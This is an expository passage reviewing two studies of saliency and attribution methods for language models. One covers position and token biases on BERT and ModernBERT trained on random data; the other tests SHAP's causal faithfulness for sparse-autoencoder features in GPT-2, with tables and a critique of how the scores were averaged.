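In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so the models could learn nothing useful. In one dataset, the tokens were only full stops and commas. An unbiased method should rank each position as the most important equally often. Kamp and colleagues trained each model from ten seeds and measured how far the rankings from six methods departed from that even spread, on a scale where 0 means no preference for any position.

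On the full stops and commas, the gradient scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, compared with 0.11 and 0.16 for Integrated Gradients. On ModernBERT, it strongly favoured the first position. Methods also preferred certain tokens. Their preference for positions was generally weaker on ModernBERT than on BERT, but their preference for particular tokens was stronger.

Two standard metrics failed to reveal any of this. Kamp and colleagues measured how much the probability of the correct label dropped when they kept only the top token and when they removed only that token. Both drops were close to zero for every method. These results are arguably correct, since the model had learned nothing and no token mattered to its predictions. The analysis of top tokens is based only on which score is highest, even if all the scores are tiny. The gradient's preference for the first position may even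 reflect a real but tiny sensitivity in the network. Kamp and colleagues attribute the bias to the methods because different methods showed different preferences on the same model, but methods that measure different quantities can have different preferences without any of them being wrong.

They also found that the method furthest from the others usually had the strongest bias, and they cautiously suggest treating outliers as less reliable. Part of this pattern is automatic, because if five methods choose positions almost evenly and one does not, that one is far from both the even distribution and the other five.

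On a real task, the position preferences were much weaker. The models learned to detect statements about cause and effect with an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, above 0.98. Each text had three sentences, and Kamp and colleagues presented them in all six orders, so a method that followed the content should choose each position equally often. BERT's maps slightly favoured the last sentence, and the gradient method no longer stood out from the others. The strong biases on random data are therefore more a warning about networks that have learned little than about saliency maps of accurate ones.

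### The size and the direction of an effect

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied saliency methods to features inside a language model. They obtained 32,768 features from the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and attributed each probe's output to the features. They then raised each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful". The table shows rank correlations between the attribution scores and the measured effects.

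| Scores | Size of the effect | Effect with its sign |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe: SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear probe: its weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Nonlinear probe: SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Nonlinear probe: Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |

The saliency methods gave some indication of how strongly a feature mattered, but not of whether it pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". The probe's weights gave some indication of the direction, but not of how strongly the feature mattered.

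The way Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the scores largely explains this. For the linear probe, all three methods reduce to

scoreⱼ = wⱼ · (average of feature j in the test sentences − its average in the background sentences)

where wⱼ is the probe's weight. Both sets of sentences come from the same collection, so the difference in brackets is mostly chance, and so is its sign. If a feature has a weight of 2 and averages 0.50 in the test sentences and 0.52 in the background, its score is −0.04, although raising the feature raises the probe's output. The size of the score still carries some information, because features with large weights and variable values tend to get larger scores. When Xie and Al-Moubayed scored each sentence separately, the correlation with the signed effect of removing a feature became positive for the linear probe, at 0.14, while the averaged scores gave −0.16.

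The methods also agreed with each other much better (0.42 to 0.80 on the nonlinear probe) than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is right. But the methods only partly account for the weak correlations. The scores explain a probe, while the interventions measure GPT-2's word predictions, and the probe and GPT-2 may use the same feature differently.

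In a further test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences and checked whether SHAP picked out the features whose activation had changed. SHAP scored 0.79 when they added a clause expressing a sentiment, but only 0.52 when they deleted the one word that expressed it, where 0.5 is chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. SHAP scores averaged over the whole test set, which take no account of the edited sentence, also reached 0.79 for added clauses, so SHAP's success there is less impressive than it looks.
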